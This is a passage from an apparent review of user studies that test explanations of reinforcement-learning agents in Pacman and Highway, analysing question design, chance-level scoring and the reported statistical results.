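- A second network, which learns to predict the agent's moves, should predict the requested action.
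- Converting the frame back should recover the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

Participants compare the original frame with the altered one. In one example, Pacman does not take the quickest path to a pill in the top right corner. In the altered frame, a ghost is gone and Pacman takes that path, so the ghost probably caused the detour. But the two frames do not show whether the agent avoids ghosts to survive or to eat more pills. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) describes an earlier method of this kind and also does not focus on the long-term effects of a series of decisions.

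The altered frame can also be wrong. The generator learns from a network that imitates the agent, so the real agent may not take the requested action when it sees the frame. Huber and colleagues therefore measured how often the agent's choice changed.

### Four ways to explain a Pacman agent's goal

Towers and colleagues compared four kinds of explanation in their goal-identification study. Two look ahead over many steps, and two explain only the agent's next action.

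**Clips of similar training situations.** The program finds a moment in the agent's training that resembles the current moment in the game, then plays a video of what the agent did there. Participants see a sequence of actions, such as Pacman eating a power pill and then hunting ghosts. However, the agent may behave differently in the current situation, and agents with different goals can behave alike for a few seconds.

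**Forecasts of future reward.** Participants read a short description and see a chart of the reward the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps. The method behind this splits the Q-value by time rather than by component. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, illustrate it with a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-values are close, at 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The forecasts over five steps look very different:

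| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |

The drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. The forecast shows when rewards arrive, which reward decomposition does not, but it doesn't label them as coins or treasure, so participants have to match the pattern to a goal. In Pacman, the forecast should show a steady stream of reward for the Survive agent and occasional bursts for the agent that hunts energy pills and ghosts. Participants must understand both the chart and the reward rules to recognise this. The method also requires changing the agent's network to predict a list of rewards instead of a single total.

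A **saliency map** highlights the parts of the game image that most influence the agent's next action. One way to make one is to alter a small area of the image and measure how much the agent's choice changes. A bright patch over a ghost shows that the ghost matters, but not whether Pacman is chasing it or running away. Towers and colleagues point out that the map helps only if the features the network relies on for a given goal are the ones people consider relevant to that goal.

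**Descriptions of the next action.** Participants read a sentence that names the agent's next move. The sentence is easy to understand but reveals very little about the agent's goals. A move to the left may lead towards a dot, away from a ghost or into one, so participants have to use the game to imagine how the move could serve each of the four goals.

### When the explanation contains the answer

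Reward decomposition has an unfair advantage in a test of an agent's priorities. Septon and colleagues asked participants whether Pacman cared more about eating normal pills or power pills, and the reward decomposition chart had a labelled bar for each, so participants could answer by naming the taller bar. One wrote that "the graph clearly shows the preference for normal pills followed by eating power pills". Participants who watched clips had to infer the preference from Pacman's movements. A higher score with the chart might therefore reflect the ability to read a chart rather than an understanding of the agent.

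The problem is worse in Pacman than on Highway because the Pacman key is based partly on the agents' Q-values, which are also the source of the bars. The Highway key is based on the weights, so it can differ from the bars, although separate heads may bring the two closer together, as in the Good Citizen example.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that their task may have particularly suited reward decomposition, which they say could explain why the choice of states made little difference to scores. They defend the method by arguing that the bars reflect the agent's "true decision-making policy", because the agent learns these values in training and uses them to choose. A saliency map is an analysis of a finished agent and may misrepresent how it works. This is a good reason to trust the bars as an account of the agent's choices, even if separate heads make them poor forecasts. But it does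 not make the test fair, because a chart that is faithful to the agent can still show participants the answer.

A better defence is that participants have to generalise, because the bars describe one state at a time and the question is about the agent as a whole. On Highway, a participant saw 15 bars in each of eight states, or 120 bars per agent, and had to combine them into a single ranking. The tallest bar can change from one state to the next, such as when the car moves out of the right lane. Participants who saw the bars still made many mistakes, so the task was not as simple as copying an answer, but some of those mistakes may have come from misreading the charts or from bars that disagreed with the key.

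Researchers could measure how much of the answer the bars reveal by writing a program that ranks the components by average bar height in the states participants saw, and scoring its ranking against the same key. If the program got nearly everything right, the test would mostly measure chart reading. They could also remove the bars and ask participants what the agent would do in a new state. Participants would then have to apply what they had learned about the agent's priorities, because they could not copy the answer from a chart.

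## The questions asked and how answers are scored

After seeing the explanations, participants answer multiple-choice questions about the agents, and researchers score the answers against an answer key. Some questions are about an agent's priorities, some are about its next move, and others require a choice between two agents. Some questions are easier to guess correctly than others, so a score of 45% can be good in one study and poor in another.

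### Ranking two reward components

In the Pacman survey by Septon and colleagues, participants watched clips of one agent and briefly described its strategy in their own words. They then answered questions such as "which component do you think the Pacman cares about more". The options were eating normal pills, eating power pills and "cares about both the same". Amitai and colleagues asked almost the same question about "the agent (green car)", for example whether it cared more about high speed or lane changes. Their participants could look at the explanations again while answering.

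In both questions, "cares about" could refer to expected score or to a choice between equally close things, and the two readings give opposite answers for the Blue Ghost agent. The Pacman instructions may also have influenced people, because they described Pacman's goal as eating as many normal pills as possible. Anyone who took this as a hint and always ranked normal pills above power pills would have been right about two of the three agents.

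Both teams report a *correctness rate*, which is the average share of comparisons that participants got right. If participant $i$ out of $N$ answers $k_i$ of $m$ comparisons correctly, the group's rate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{m}$$

The average does not show how much each participant understood. In the first COViz study, the best group had a correctness rate of 0.64. Everyone in that group may have partly understood the agents, but the rate would be the same if 46% knew every answer and the rest guessed among three options (0.46 + 0.54 × 1/3 = 0.64).

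Partial knowledge can also earn a high score. Someone who knows only an agent's top priority will get both comparisons involving it right. If they guess the answer to the third comparison from its three options, they will average 78%, well above the best group's rate.

A stricter score would count the agents whose priorities a participant got entirely right. The researchers should already have this count, because Amitai and colleagues paid a bonus of 30 cents for each agent whose preferences a participant identified correctly. Septon and colleagues did the same in their Pacman study, but paid 10 cents per correct answer on Highway.

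### What guessing would score

A participant who guesses at random gets a comparison right half the time if there are two options, and a third of the time if "both the same" is also available. With three comparisons per agent, the probability of getting all of them right is 1/8 with two options and 1/27 with three.

People who guess a ranking and answer consistently with it are more likely to get all three comparisons right than people who guess each one separately. Three components can be ranked in six ways without ties, so a guessed ranking has a 1/6 chance of being right. The other two of the eight possible answer patterns are circular, such as putting speed above lane changes, lane changes above the right lane, and the right lane above speed. With ties allowed, there are 13 possible rankings, so the chance is 1/13. Without ties, answering consistently does not improve the expected correctness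 rate, because each comparison still has a 50% chance of being right.

The chance level for COViz was probably 1/3, but Amitai and colleagues give the wording of the question without listing the answer options. They describe rates of 0.42 for COViz alone and 0.45 for reward decomposition alone as better than random, which is true only if chance is below one half, yet they also compare some results with a coin toss. In a 2023 extended abstract, Septon and colleagues say that participants could mark an agent as indifferent between two components, which would make three options. The abstract probably describes the same experiments, since it reports 90 participants in the first study and 50 in the second, and the full paper reports 88 in the three matching conditions of its first study and 50 recruited for its second.

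But "indifferent" was never the right answer for these three cars, because each had a different weight on every component. Suppose participants who know nothing choose "indifferent" in a share $q$ of their answers and otherwise pick one of the two components at random. Their expected score is

$$\frac{1-q}{2}$$

Participants who knew nothing would average 1/3 if they used all three options equally, 0.42 if they chose "indifferent" 16% of the time, 0.45 if they chose it 10% of the time, and 1/2 if they never chose it. The rates for COViz and reward decomposition alone are therefore weak evidence of understanding unless we know how often participants chose "indifferent".

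In Septon and colleagues' study, the middle option was correct for one Highway agent, Basic, because its weights on speed and lane changes were both zero. Including more pairs for which the middle option is correct would discourage participants from ruling it out.

### Naming the most important objects

Huber and colleagues asked which objects mattered most to a Pacman agent's strategy. Participants chose up to two from a list of six: Pacman, normal pills, power pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. They earned a point if they chose the one object in the answer key and no other. Choosing Pacman as well did not affect the score, because every agent relies on knowing where Pacman is. There were three agents, so the maximum score was 3.

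There are 6 ways to choose one object and 15 ways to choose two, which makes 21 possible selections. Two of them earn the point: the correct object alone, and the correct object with Pacman. If a guesser is equally likely to make any of the 21 selections, the expected total is

$$3 \times \frac{2}{21} \approx 0.29$$

Someone who always picks one object at random can expect a total of 0.5 points, and someone who always picks two at random can expect 0.2. Someone who always picks Pacman and one other object at random can expect 0.6, since each guess has a one in five chance of being right.

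This scoring rule penalises some reasonable answers. For the blue-ghost agent, a participant could sensibly choose both blue ghosts and the power pills that make them edible. That answer scores zero, as does any other pair without Pacman, even though the question allows two choices.

Participants who choose Pacman therefore have an advantage, because Pacman uses up one of their two choices without a penalty. Huber and colleagues found that the groups' rates of choosing Pacman followed a similar pattern to their scores. The better explanations may have drawn attention to both Pacman and the correct object. But the marking rule could also account for part of the difference in scores. The researchers could check this by comparing only participants who chose Pacman.

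### Identifying a goal

Towers and colleagues asked "what goal is the agent pursuing?" and listed the four goals they had used in training. Each participant answered four such questions for each of the four types of explanation, 16 in all.

A participant who guesses has a 25% chance of getting each question right. With only four questions per explanation, individual scores are noisy. Guessing on all four gives a 68% chance of getting at least one right, so one correct answer doesn't show that a participant understood the explanation. The chance of getting three or more right by guessing is 5%.

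Guessing can also make some goals look easier to recognise than others. When participants read a description of the agent's next action, they chose Survive in 144 of 400 answers but Eat Energy Pills and Ghosts in 59. If they had chosen at those rates while ignoring the explanation, they would have correctly identified about 36% of the Survive agents and 15% of the energy-pill agents. Accuracy on a single goal should be compared with these figures rather than with 25%.

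A question can also go the other way and ask people to predict behaviour from rewards. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, gave 15 people without AI expertise a table of the points an agent could earn and asked which of three videos showed the resulting behaviour. The tasks involved a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car picking up a passenger. Participants chose correctly 91% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance.

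These tasks were simple and had no random events, so the result may not apply to a busy road. Still, it suggests that laypeople can understand how rewards lead to behaviour. Low scores in the other studies may be due more to the difficulty of inferring rewards from an explanation.

### Predicting the agent's behaviour

Gyevnar and Towers compare four kinds of question that could test whether an explanation helps a developer find faults in an agent. They also suggest recording how long participants take to answer.

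| Test | What participants do | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next move or moves | Easy to check; works in any environment | Can be easy to guess; hard to set up with many possible actions; says little about long-term aims |
| Goal | Choose the agent's overall goal from a list | Easy to measure; holds up when the environment varies | Needs several reward functions, each with a description and a trained agent |
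| Sub-goal | Predict what the agent will try to do over its next few actions | Says more about behaviour over long runs | No agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual policy | Identify what would have to change for the agent to act differently | Easy to check; works in any environment | Finding the smallest change takes a lot of computation |

This list does not include ranking an agent's reward components. The goal test is the most similar item, but Gyevnar and Towers define it for reward functions that do not overlap, whereas the Highway cars earn points for the same things in different proportions.

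GANterfactual-RL could not be compared fairly with other methods in the counterfactual test, because its altered frames give away the answer. Gyevnar and Towers think sub-goal questions avoid this problem, because explanations that mention the next action or the final goal don't reveal the steps in between. But the answer key for these questions is hard to write. If a car moves left, someone has to decide whether its sub-goal is to change lanes or to overtake, and the agent's training doesn't determine which is correct.

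Next-action questions have clear correct answers, but their chance level can be misleading. Highway has five actions, so a random guesser would be right 20% of the time. But a car on an open road may continue as before in most states. If it did so in 60% of the test states, someone who always gave that answer would score 60% without understanding anything about the agent. Researchers can account for this by including each action equally often, or by comparing scores with the percentage of test states in which the most common action is correct.

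The *RACCER* study tested whether participants could predict agents' actions and whether they knew the agents' preferences. Participants saw 10 game states with counterfactual explanations for each of two agents with different reward functions.

*Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used predictions to test knowledge of priorities. Participants knew which features of a task raised or lowered a robot's score, but not by how much. They had to infer these weights from demonstrations and then predict the robot's behaviour in new environments. The tests had three levels of difficulty. This method avoids the ambiguity of the phrase "cares about", but a wrong answer is harder to interpret, because a participant may have inferred the weights correctly and then made a mistake planning the robot's route.

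### Choosing between two agents

Huber and colleagues also asked participants which of two Pacman agents they would want to play on their behalf. For each pair, participants chose which agent they would want if the goal was to score more points, and which if the goal was to survive longer. They could see the same game states and explanations as before, along with their own earlier descriptions of the agents. The researchers left out one survival comparison, so there were five scored questions, and random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

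To answer well, participants need to understand the game as well as the agents. Huber and colleagues note that people often assume an agent that survives longer will also score more points. A participant who believed this, but recognised the fear-ghosts agent as the best survivor, would get both survival questions right. They would get both questions about its points wrong, because it had the lowest score. If they guessed which of the other two agents scored more, they would average 2.5, the same as someone who guessed every answer, even though they had understood what the fear-ghosts agent does.

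*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* used a simpler question. Participants saw two agents playing the arcade game Space Invaders, in which the player shoots at descending aliens, and had to say which one was flawed, so chance was 50%. Every participant saw both agents with and without explanations. The flawed agent could not see its own laser cannon. Participants could identify it without working out either agent's strategy because, as Huber and colleagues point out, one object never changed in the explanations.

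### Do the scores show that people can tell agents apart?

Most questions in these studies are about one agent at a time. Amitai and colleagues say they asked participants to predict "preference differences between agents", but each question was about a single car. Towers and colleagues describe the task in Septon and colleagues' study as choosing the better of two agents, but the questions in the published survey are about the priorities of one Pacman at a time.

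A participant can score well on such questions without noticing any difference between the agents. The table shows the correct answers for the three COViz cars, based on each car's weights and assuming the survey covered all three pairs of components. The last column gives the answers of someone who thinks all three cars have the same priorities.

| Comparison | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Same answer every time |
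|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed or lane changes | lane changes | speed | lane changes | lane changes |
| Speed or right lane | right lane | speed | right lane | right lane |
| Lane changes or right lane | right lane | lane changes | lane changes | lane changes |

Each answer in the last column is right for two of the three cars, so this participant would score 67%. The best group in either COViz study averaged 64%. Participants are unlikely to have chosen this exact ranking for every car, and another choice could score as low as 33%. But we can't rule out from the correctness rate alone that some participants saw little difference between the cars.

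To know how Agents 1 and 3 differ, a participant must see that Agent 1 prioritizes the right lane over lane changes and that Agent 3 does the opposite, which takes two correct answers. If each answer is right 64% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right only 0.64 × 0.64 = 41% of the time.

The errors may not be independent, since people who understand one car are more likely to understand another. With 64% accuracy on each question, the share who get both right could be from 28% to 64%. Counting the participants who answered correctly for both agents on the pairs where the agents differ would give the actual figure.

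Even two perfect rankings do not show which agent cares more about speed. Suppose Car A and Car B have these invented weights:

| | Speed | Lane changes | Right lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Car B | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Which car values speed more depends on the measure. Car A ranks speed first and Car B ranks it second, but speed makes up 45% of Car B's total weight and only 40% of Car A's. The answer also depends on what the car would have to give up. For one unit of speed, Car B would give up 9 lane changes and Car A only about 1, but Car A would give up 1.6 units of right-lane driving and Car B only 0.9.

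A question about two agents should therefore name the trade-off. For example, researchers could show both cars behind a slower one in the right lane and ask which will pull out to overtake. They could find the correct answer by running both agents from that state instead of comparing weights. The disagreement states that Gajcin and colleagues used would be a good source of such questions if the two agents are equally skilled.

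### Repairing a faulty agent

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, object that predicting an agent's behaviour is only one kind of understanding. They propose that someone understands a mechanism if they can fix it when it breaks. Gyevnar and Towers included task completion as a test for teams of people and agents, but not for developers looking for faults. Gyevnar also co-wrote the 2026 paper.

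Their planned benchmark, EvalXRL, uses a language model in place of a human developer. The model receives a deliberately broken agent, its code and one explanation method. It can use the method repeatedly, run experiments, change the code and retrain the agent before submitting a repair. It does not have to say what was wrong. If $P$ is the agent's performance on its task, the repair score is

$$\frac{P_{\text{repaired}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{healthy}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

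with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For example, if the broken agent earns 20 points, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 60, the score is 0.5. Rachum and colleagues would then subtract the score that the same model achieves with no explanation, to separate the value of the explanation from the model's own skill at finding bugs.

Some of the planned faults are mistakes in an agent's priorities. In one small grid world, the designers lower the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, so the agent stays near small treasures worth 1 point each. In another version, they lower the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3. A large treasure five steps away is then worth only 10 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.02 to the agent, while a small one that is one step away is worth 0.3. Both agents would neglect the large treasure, so someone who correctly reported that they prefer small ones might still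 not know whether to correct the reward or the discount factor.

EvalXRL presents a study design and hypotheses but has no results yet. One hypothesis is that some explanations will lead to worse repairs than no explanation would, because they draw attention to a real symptom that did not cause the fault.

Repair is also an imperfect test of understanding, because fixing a fault takes programming skill as well as a correct diagnosis. To measure how much skill matters, Rachum and colleagues plan, in some runs, to tell the model in plain language what is wrong and see how far its repairs still fall short. The model may also recognise common bugs from its training data, and it reads text and charts differently from a person. Rachum and colleagues therefore propose a comparison with about 12 people who have software engineering experience. These people would answer prediction questions of the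 kind Gyevnar and Towers describe, because repairs would reflect their programming skill as well as the quality of the explanation.

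## Results when participants rank an agent's priorities

Two lines of work asked participants to rank an agent's reward components in pairs. Septon and colleagues reported two experiments in 2022, with a conference version in 2023, and Amitai and colleagues reported two studies of COViz in 2023. Their results differ on whether combining explanations helps. Septon and colleagues found that reward decomposition raised scores, but that better-chosen states did not clearly raise them further. In the COViz studies, people who saw clips and bars together did much better than people who saw either alone.

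### Reward decomposition and HIGHLIGHTS

Septon and colleagues varied two things: whether participants saw reward decomposition bars, and how a program picked the states they saw. It picked them either with HIGHLIGHTS or at random, a method called frequency sampling that mostly turns up common situations. This gave four groups:

| | Frequency sampling | HIGHLIGHTS |
|---|---|---|
| Clips without bars | baseline | HIGHLIGHTS alone |
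| Still images with bars | reward decomposition alone | both |

Septon and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one group, and each participant judged every agent in one environment, in random order. Because a random sample of states can be unusually informative or uninformative, they prepared 10 frequency-sampled summaries for Highway and 5 for Pacman. After exclusions, 127 people remained in the Highway experiment and 159 in the Pacman experiment. The researchers expected bars and HIGHLIGHTS each to beat the baseline, and the combination to do best.

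The study compared groups with the Mann-Whitney test, which pairs each participant in one group with each participant in the other. The statistic $U$ is the number of pairs in which the member of the first group scored higher, with a tie counting as half. The *p-value* is the probability of a $U$ at least as lopsided as the one observed if the displays made no difference. Most of the tests were one-sided, meaning they checked only for a difference in the predicted direction.

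| Comparison | Highway | Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Bars alone against baseline | U = 736, p = 0.014 | U = 1187, p < 0.001 |
| Bars alone against HIGHLIGHTS alone | U = 791, p = 0.017 | U = 1176, p < 0.001 |
| Both against baseline | U = 532, p = 0.014 | U = 1286, p < 0.001 |
| Both against HIGHLIGHTS alone | U = 571, p = 0.018 | U = 1332, p < 0.001 |
| HIGHLIGHTS alone against baseline | no significant difference | U = 935, p = 0.002 |
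| Both against bars alone | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Participants with bars did better than participants with clips in all eight comparisons. However, none of the Highway results would be significant on its own under a strict correction for multiple testing. With six comparisons in an environment, that correction would require a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008.

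But four of those comparisons test whether bars help, so their counts can be added and tested together. On Highway, the participant with bars came out ahead in 736 + 791 + 532 + 571 = 2,630 pairs. If 127 people are split into a group with bars and a group without, they can form at most 63 × 64 = 4,032 pairs, so this is at least 65% of them, where 50% would mean no effect. A single Mann-Whitney test on that total gives a p-value of about 0.0015, which is good evidence that the bars helped on Highway too.

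The same sum for Pacman is 4,981 out of at most 6,320 pairs, or 79%. The effect was probably larger because the Pacman chart was simpler, with 20 bars per agent (four components in each of five states) compared with 120 for Highway. Another likely reason is that the Pacman answer key came partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display.

The groups with bars also saw still images, while the other groups saw clips, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding bars from the effect of removing movement. The bars helped more than these results suggest if movement carries useful information about an agent's priorities, and less if stills are easier to study than clips.

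HIGHLIGHTS improved scores only in Pacman, and only for participants who did not see bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that the choice of states made little difference in Highway because agents there have too few ways to behave differently. For Pacman, they quote a participant who noticed that the agent "would go for a power pill, eat it and turn around". That remark closely resembles the worked example in the survey's instructions. HIGHLIGHTS may have helped partly because its clips contained more scenes like the one participants had just learned to interpret.

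### Close priorities

The combination did not beat bars alone overall, but Septon and colleagues argue that it helped when an agent valued two components almost equally. They give one example from each environment. The Fast and Furious car had a weight of 8 on speed and 5 on lane changes, and the Blue Ghost agent had similar Q-values for blue ghosts and normal pills. The table gives the share of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

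| Display | Fast and Furious | Blue Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.55 (0.41 to 0.69) | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| Bars alone | 0.44 (0.34 to 0.54) | 0.20 (0.17 to 0.46) |
| HIGHLIGHTS alone | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) | 0.30 (0.2 to 0.5) |
| Baseline | 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33) | 0.12 (0 to 0.23) |

The Blue Ghost interval for bars alone is almost certainly a misprint. It repeats the interval in the row above, and the estimate, 0.20, is near the bottom of the interval when it should be near the middle. For a group of about 40 people, the interval would run from roughly 0.08 to 0.32. Both versions of the paper contain the same numbers.

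The claim about close priorities depends on the first two rows. Their intervals overlap heavily for Fast and Furious, but overlap does not settle the matter, because two groups can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little. A better check is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. The two intervals extend 0.14 and 0.10 either side of their averages, so the difference is

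$$(0.55 - 0.44) \pm \sqrt{0.14^2 + 0.10^2} \approx 0.11 \pm 0.17$$

The interval around the first difference of 0.11 runs from −0.06 to 0.28, so HIGHLIGHTS might have added a good deal to the bars or nothing. The Blue Ghost difference is also 0.11, with a margin of about 0.19 for groups of 40. Averaging the two cases reduces the margin to about 0.13, but the interval still includes zero.

By the same calculation, the bars did help people see that the Fast and Furious car put speed first. Bars alone beat the baseline by 0.26 ± 0.18, and bars with HIGHLIGHTS beat HIGHLIGHTS alone by 0.29 ± 0.21. For the Blue Ghost agent, the bars made almost no difference once people had HIGHLIGHTS states (0.31 against 0.30), so any improvement came from the choice of states.

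The Fast and Furious intervals may be too narrow. If each participant answered one question about speed and lane changes, an interval of 0.34 to 0.54 would require about 95 answers, three times the size of an average group. The score may instead average several questions about the car, but then it would not measure the close pair alone.

Two examples are also weak support for a general claim. Dazed and Confused had the same gap as Fast and Furious (8 for lane changes and 5 for the right lane), and the Good Citizen had a smaller one (3 for lane changes and 1 for speed). Septon and colleagues don't report separate results for those pairs. If the combination helps with close priorities, it should also help with those pairs.

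Most people got the close cases wrong. The question had three options, so a guesser would be right a third of the time, but both groups that watched Fast and Furious without bars averaged less than that. They seem to have been misled rather than merely unsure. This may be because a fast car has to keep pulling out around slower ones, and a lane change is easier to see in a short clip than a difference in speed. In the Blue Ghost case, even the best group averaged slightly below a third. The instructions stressed normal pills, which may have pushed people towards the wrong answer.

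### COViz and reward decomposition

Amitai and colleagues used only Highway, with three of the four sets of weights from the earlier experiment. Their first study was between-subjects and had 115 participants after exclusions. One group saw COViz clips, one saw reward decomposition, one saw both, and a control group saw an ordinary summary, which showed clips of the agent's driving without explaining individual decisions.

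In the second study, 49 people saw all three explanations, each with a different car. The researchers paired cars with explanations at random so that no explanation always went with the easiest car, but they always showed the combined display last.

The table gives the correctness rates. The last two columns correct them for guessing, on the assumption that a participant either knows an answer or guesses blindly. If $g$ is the chance level, the share of answers that participants knew is

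$$\frac{\text{correctness rate} - g}{1 - g}$$

or zero if the score is below chance.

| Study and display | Participants | Correctness rate | Known if chance is 1/3 | Known if chance is 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, summary only | 27 | 0.31 | 0% | 0% |
| 1, COViz | 30 | 0.42 | 13% | 0% |
| 1, reward decomposition | 31 | 0.45 | 18% | 0% |
| 1, both | 27 | 0.64 | 46% | 28% |
| 2, COViz | 49 | 0.40 | 10% | 0% |
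| 2, reward decomposition | 49 | 0.48 | 22% | 0% |
| 2, both | 49 | 0.63 | 45% | 26% |

Participants who saw both explanations together did much better than those who saw either one alone. In the first study, the comparison with reward decomposition gave U = 204 and the comparison with COViz gave U = 657.5 (both p < 0.001). These U values count pairs in opposite directions. When both are counted in the same direction, the participant with both explanations did better in 76% of pairs against reward decomposition and 81% against COViz. In the second study, the figures were 68% and 76% (U = 767 and U = 1814.5, both p < 0.001). COViz and reward decomposition did not differ significantly in either study (p = 0.22 and p = 0.064).

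The combined display also beat the summary alone (U = 607, p = 0.002), but these two numbers are inconsistent. With two groups of 27, a U of 607 means that the combined display did better in 83% of pairs, which should give a p-value below 0.0001. One of the two numbers is probably a misprint, but the difference is significant either way.

How well the single explanations did depends on the chance level. If each participant compared all three pairs of components for each car and every answer was independent, the margin of error would be about 0.06 in the first study and 0.08 in the second. It would be somewhat larger if some people are consistently better at the task than others.

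If participants had three options, chance was 1/3. Those shown reward decomposition scored above chance in both studies, while those shown COViz scored above it in the first (0.36 to 0.48) but not clearly above it in the second (0.32 to 0.48). If participants had two options, chance was 1/2. In both studies, scores with COViz were then below chance, and scores with reward decomposition were indistinguishable from it. Only participants shown the combined display scored above both possible chance levels in both studies.

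A comparison with the control group does not depend on the number of options. The control group scored 0.31, close to blind guessing among three options. The COViz group, which watched similar clips with the red rectangle added, scored 0.11 higher. Given a margin of error of at least 0.08 on that difference, the rectangle probably helped, but Amitai and colleagues do not report a test of either single explanation against the control.

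It is also unclear whether the control group was part of the original experiment. The extended abstract by Septon and colleagues, which appears to describe the same studies, lists only the other three displays. If the researchers recruited the control group later, they did not randomly assign participants between it and the other groups, so its participants may differ from the rest.

The second study confirms the first with new participants but uses the same cars. Everyone who judged a given car also saw the same four scenes, so the main results come from only 12 scenes. When Amitai and colleagues repeated the first study with randomly sampled scenes, the combined display did better only on the less informative scenes, and the three explanations did not differ significantly on the informative ones. The combined display's advantage may therefore depend on which scenes people see. It is unknown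 whether that advantage would extend to other cars or to another environment.

The second study used a Mann-Whitney test, which treats the scores for two displays as coming from different people, but the same 49 people produced both sets of scores. A paired test, which compares each person's own scores, would have been more suitable. Ignoring the pairing usually makes a real difference harder to detect, so it is unlikely to have produced the combined display's lead.

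### The results for Agent 1

When Amitai and colleagues broke down the first study's results by car, the combined display did best for all three, with the largest advantage for Agent 1. They regard Agent 1 as the tricky car, so they conclude that combining explanations is especially useful for challenging behaviour.

The paper describes Agent 1 as putting lane changes ahead of the right lane, but this fits the weights of Agent 3 (8 on lane changes, 5 on the right lane and 1 on speed), not those of Agent 1. Either the description is wrong, or the labels are switched in the table or in the breakdown by car.

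With Agent 3, viewers have to work out whether the car prefers the right lane or weaving. With Agent 1, the hard part is recognizing that it values lane changes above speed even though it rarely changes lanes. Bars might help with both problems, but a COViz clip would probably help more with Agent 3, since it could show a lane change that the car didn't make.

A mistake in the answer key would be more serious than a mislabelled chart, but its effect would be limited. The correct answers for Agents 1 and 3 differ on only one of the three comparisons, lane changes against the right lane. If the researchers had swapped the two agents' keys, two of the nine answers would have been wrong, and a participant who understood all three agents perfectly would have scored 0.78. This error would have lowered the best-informed group's score the most, so it is unlikely to explain why the combined display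 produced the highest scores.

The claim about challenging behaviour is weaker than the overall result, even if the labels are correct. One of the three agents was bound to show the largest gain, and Amitai and colleagues report no test of whether Agent 1's gain exceeded the others' by more than chance.

### Why the combination helped in only one line of work

The two teams combined different things. In Septon and colleagues' experiments, people who saw "both" and people who saw bars alone all looked at still images with bars. HIGHLIGHTS changed only which moments appeared. The combined COViz display showed a chart beside a clip of what the car did and what it would have done otherwise. A null result for better-chosen moments is therefore compatible with a large benefit from adding a clip.

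Septon and colleagues chose still images partly because saliency maps laid over Pacman videos had done little to improve participants' understanding in an earlier experiment. They recommend stills for similar combinations in future. The COViz result suggests that the problem is limited to maps that move with the game, which are hard to read, and does not extend to a fixed chart beside a moving clip. The earlier experiments did not test an ordinary HIGHLIGHTS clip beside a chart, so they do not show whether it would have helped.

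The charts also differed. The combined COViz display apparently added both a clip and bars for the alternative action. Part of its gain may therefore have come from the added bars, since participants in the earlier Highway experiment already had that information from the bars alone.

Differences between the environments do not fully explain the disagreement, because it also appears within Highway. Only one line of work used Pacman, but both used Highway, with the same weights for three cars. Sample size is not a good explanation either. The first COViz study detected its difference with about 30 people per group, and the groups in the earlier Highway experiment averaged 32, so that experiment would probably have detected a benefit as large as the one from adding clips.

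The amount of material participants saw may have contributed to these results. Septon and colleagues' Highway participants saw eight states per car, and COViz participants saw four. People who have studied eight full charts may learn little more from a better choice of states, while people with four partial charts have more to gain from any addition to them.

Amitai and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with a simple strategy game, in which only participants who saw both saliency maps and reward bars understood the agent significantly better than a control group. Here too, the second explanation added a different kind of information.

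To isolate the clip's effect, researchers could show everyone bars for both actions and vary only the clip: no clip, a clip of the path the car took, or a clip of both paths. If only the clip of both paths raised scores, people would be learning from comparing outcomes.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Ofra Amir of the Technion co-wrote both lines of work, which together include four experiments with a total of 450 participants after exclusions. No direct extension or replication by another team from 2025 or 2026 has been found. The most similar later experiments use agents with different aims but address other questions.

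Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, trained six agents with different reward weightings to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. Participants corrected an agent's moves, and a program then replaced it with another of the six that better matched the corrections. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side and decided whether to accept the change. They were better at telling whether an update had helped when the program showed the two agents on a board where their scores differed most.

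The correct answer came from the agents' average scores on 18 boards under one fixed reward function, which avoids the problem of comparing weights between agents. But participants only had to say which agent performed better, and they could do that by seeing one agent walk into lava, without knowing how either agent ranked the balls.

In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants read a written summary of an agent and picked the video that matched it. The three agents were goal-directed, short-sighted and random. The random agent has no priorities to rank, and the short-sighted one may have the same preferences as the goal-directed one but plan badly. Success at this task therefore depends on recognising differences in ability as well as preference.

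## Results when participants identify goals or compare agents

Other experiments asked participants to tell agents apart, or to do something closer to that than ranking one agent's priorities. Participants picked an agent's goal from a list, named the object it prioritised most, chose the better of two agents, or said which of two cars gave more weight to something. They did well at some of these tasks and little better than guessing at others. The displays that helped them recognise an agent's priority did not always help them choose between agents.

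### Naming a Pacman agent's goal

Towers and colleagues recruited 100 people in North America and the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. For each of 20 moments from the game, the researchers produced an explanation of what each of the four agents would do. Because all four agents faced the same situations, participants could not work out an agent's goal from the situation alone. Every participant saw all four kinds of explanation in random order and answered four questions about each, for a total of 400 answers per kind.

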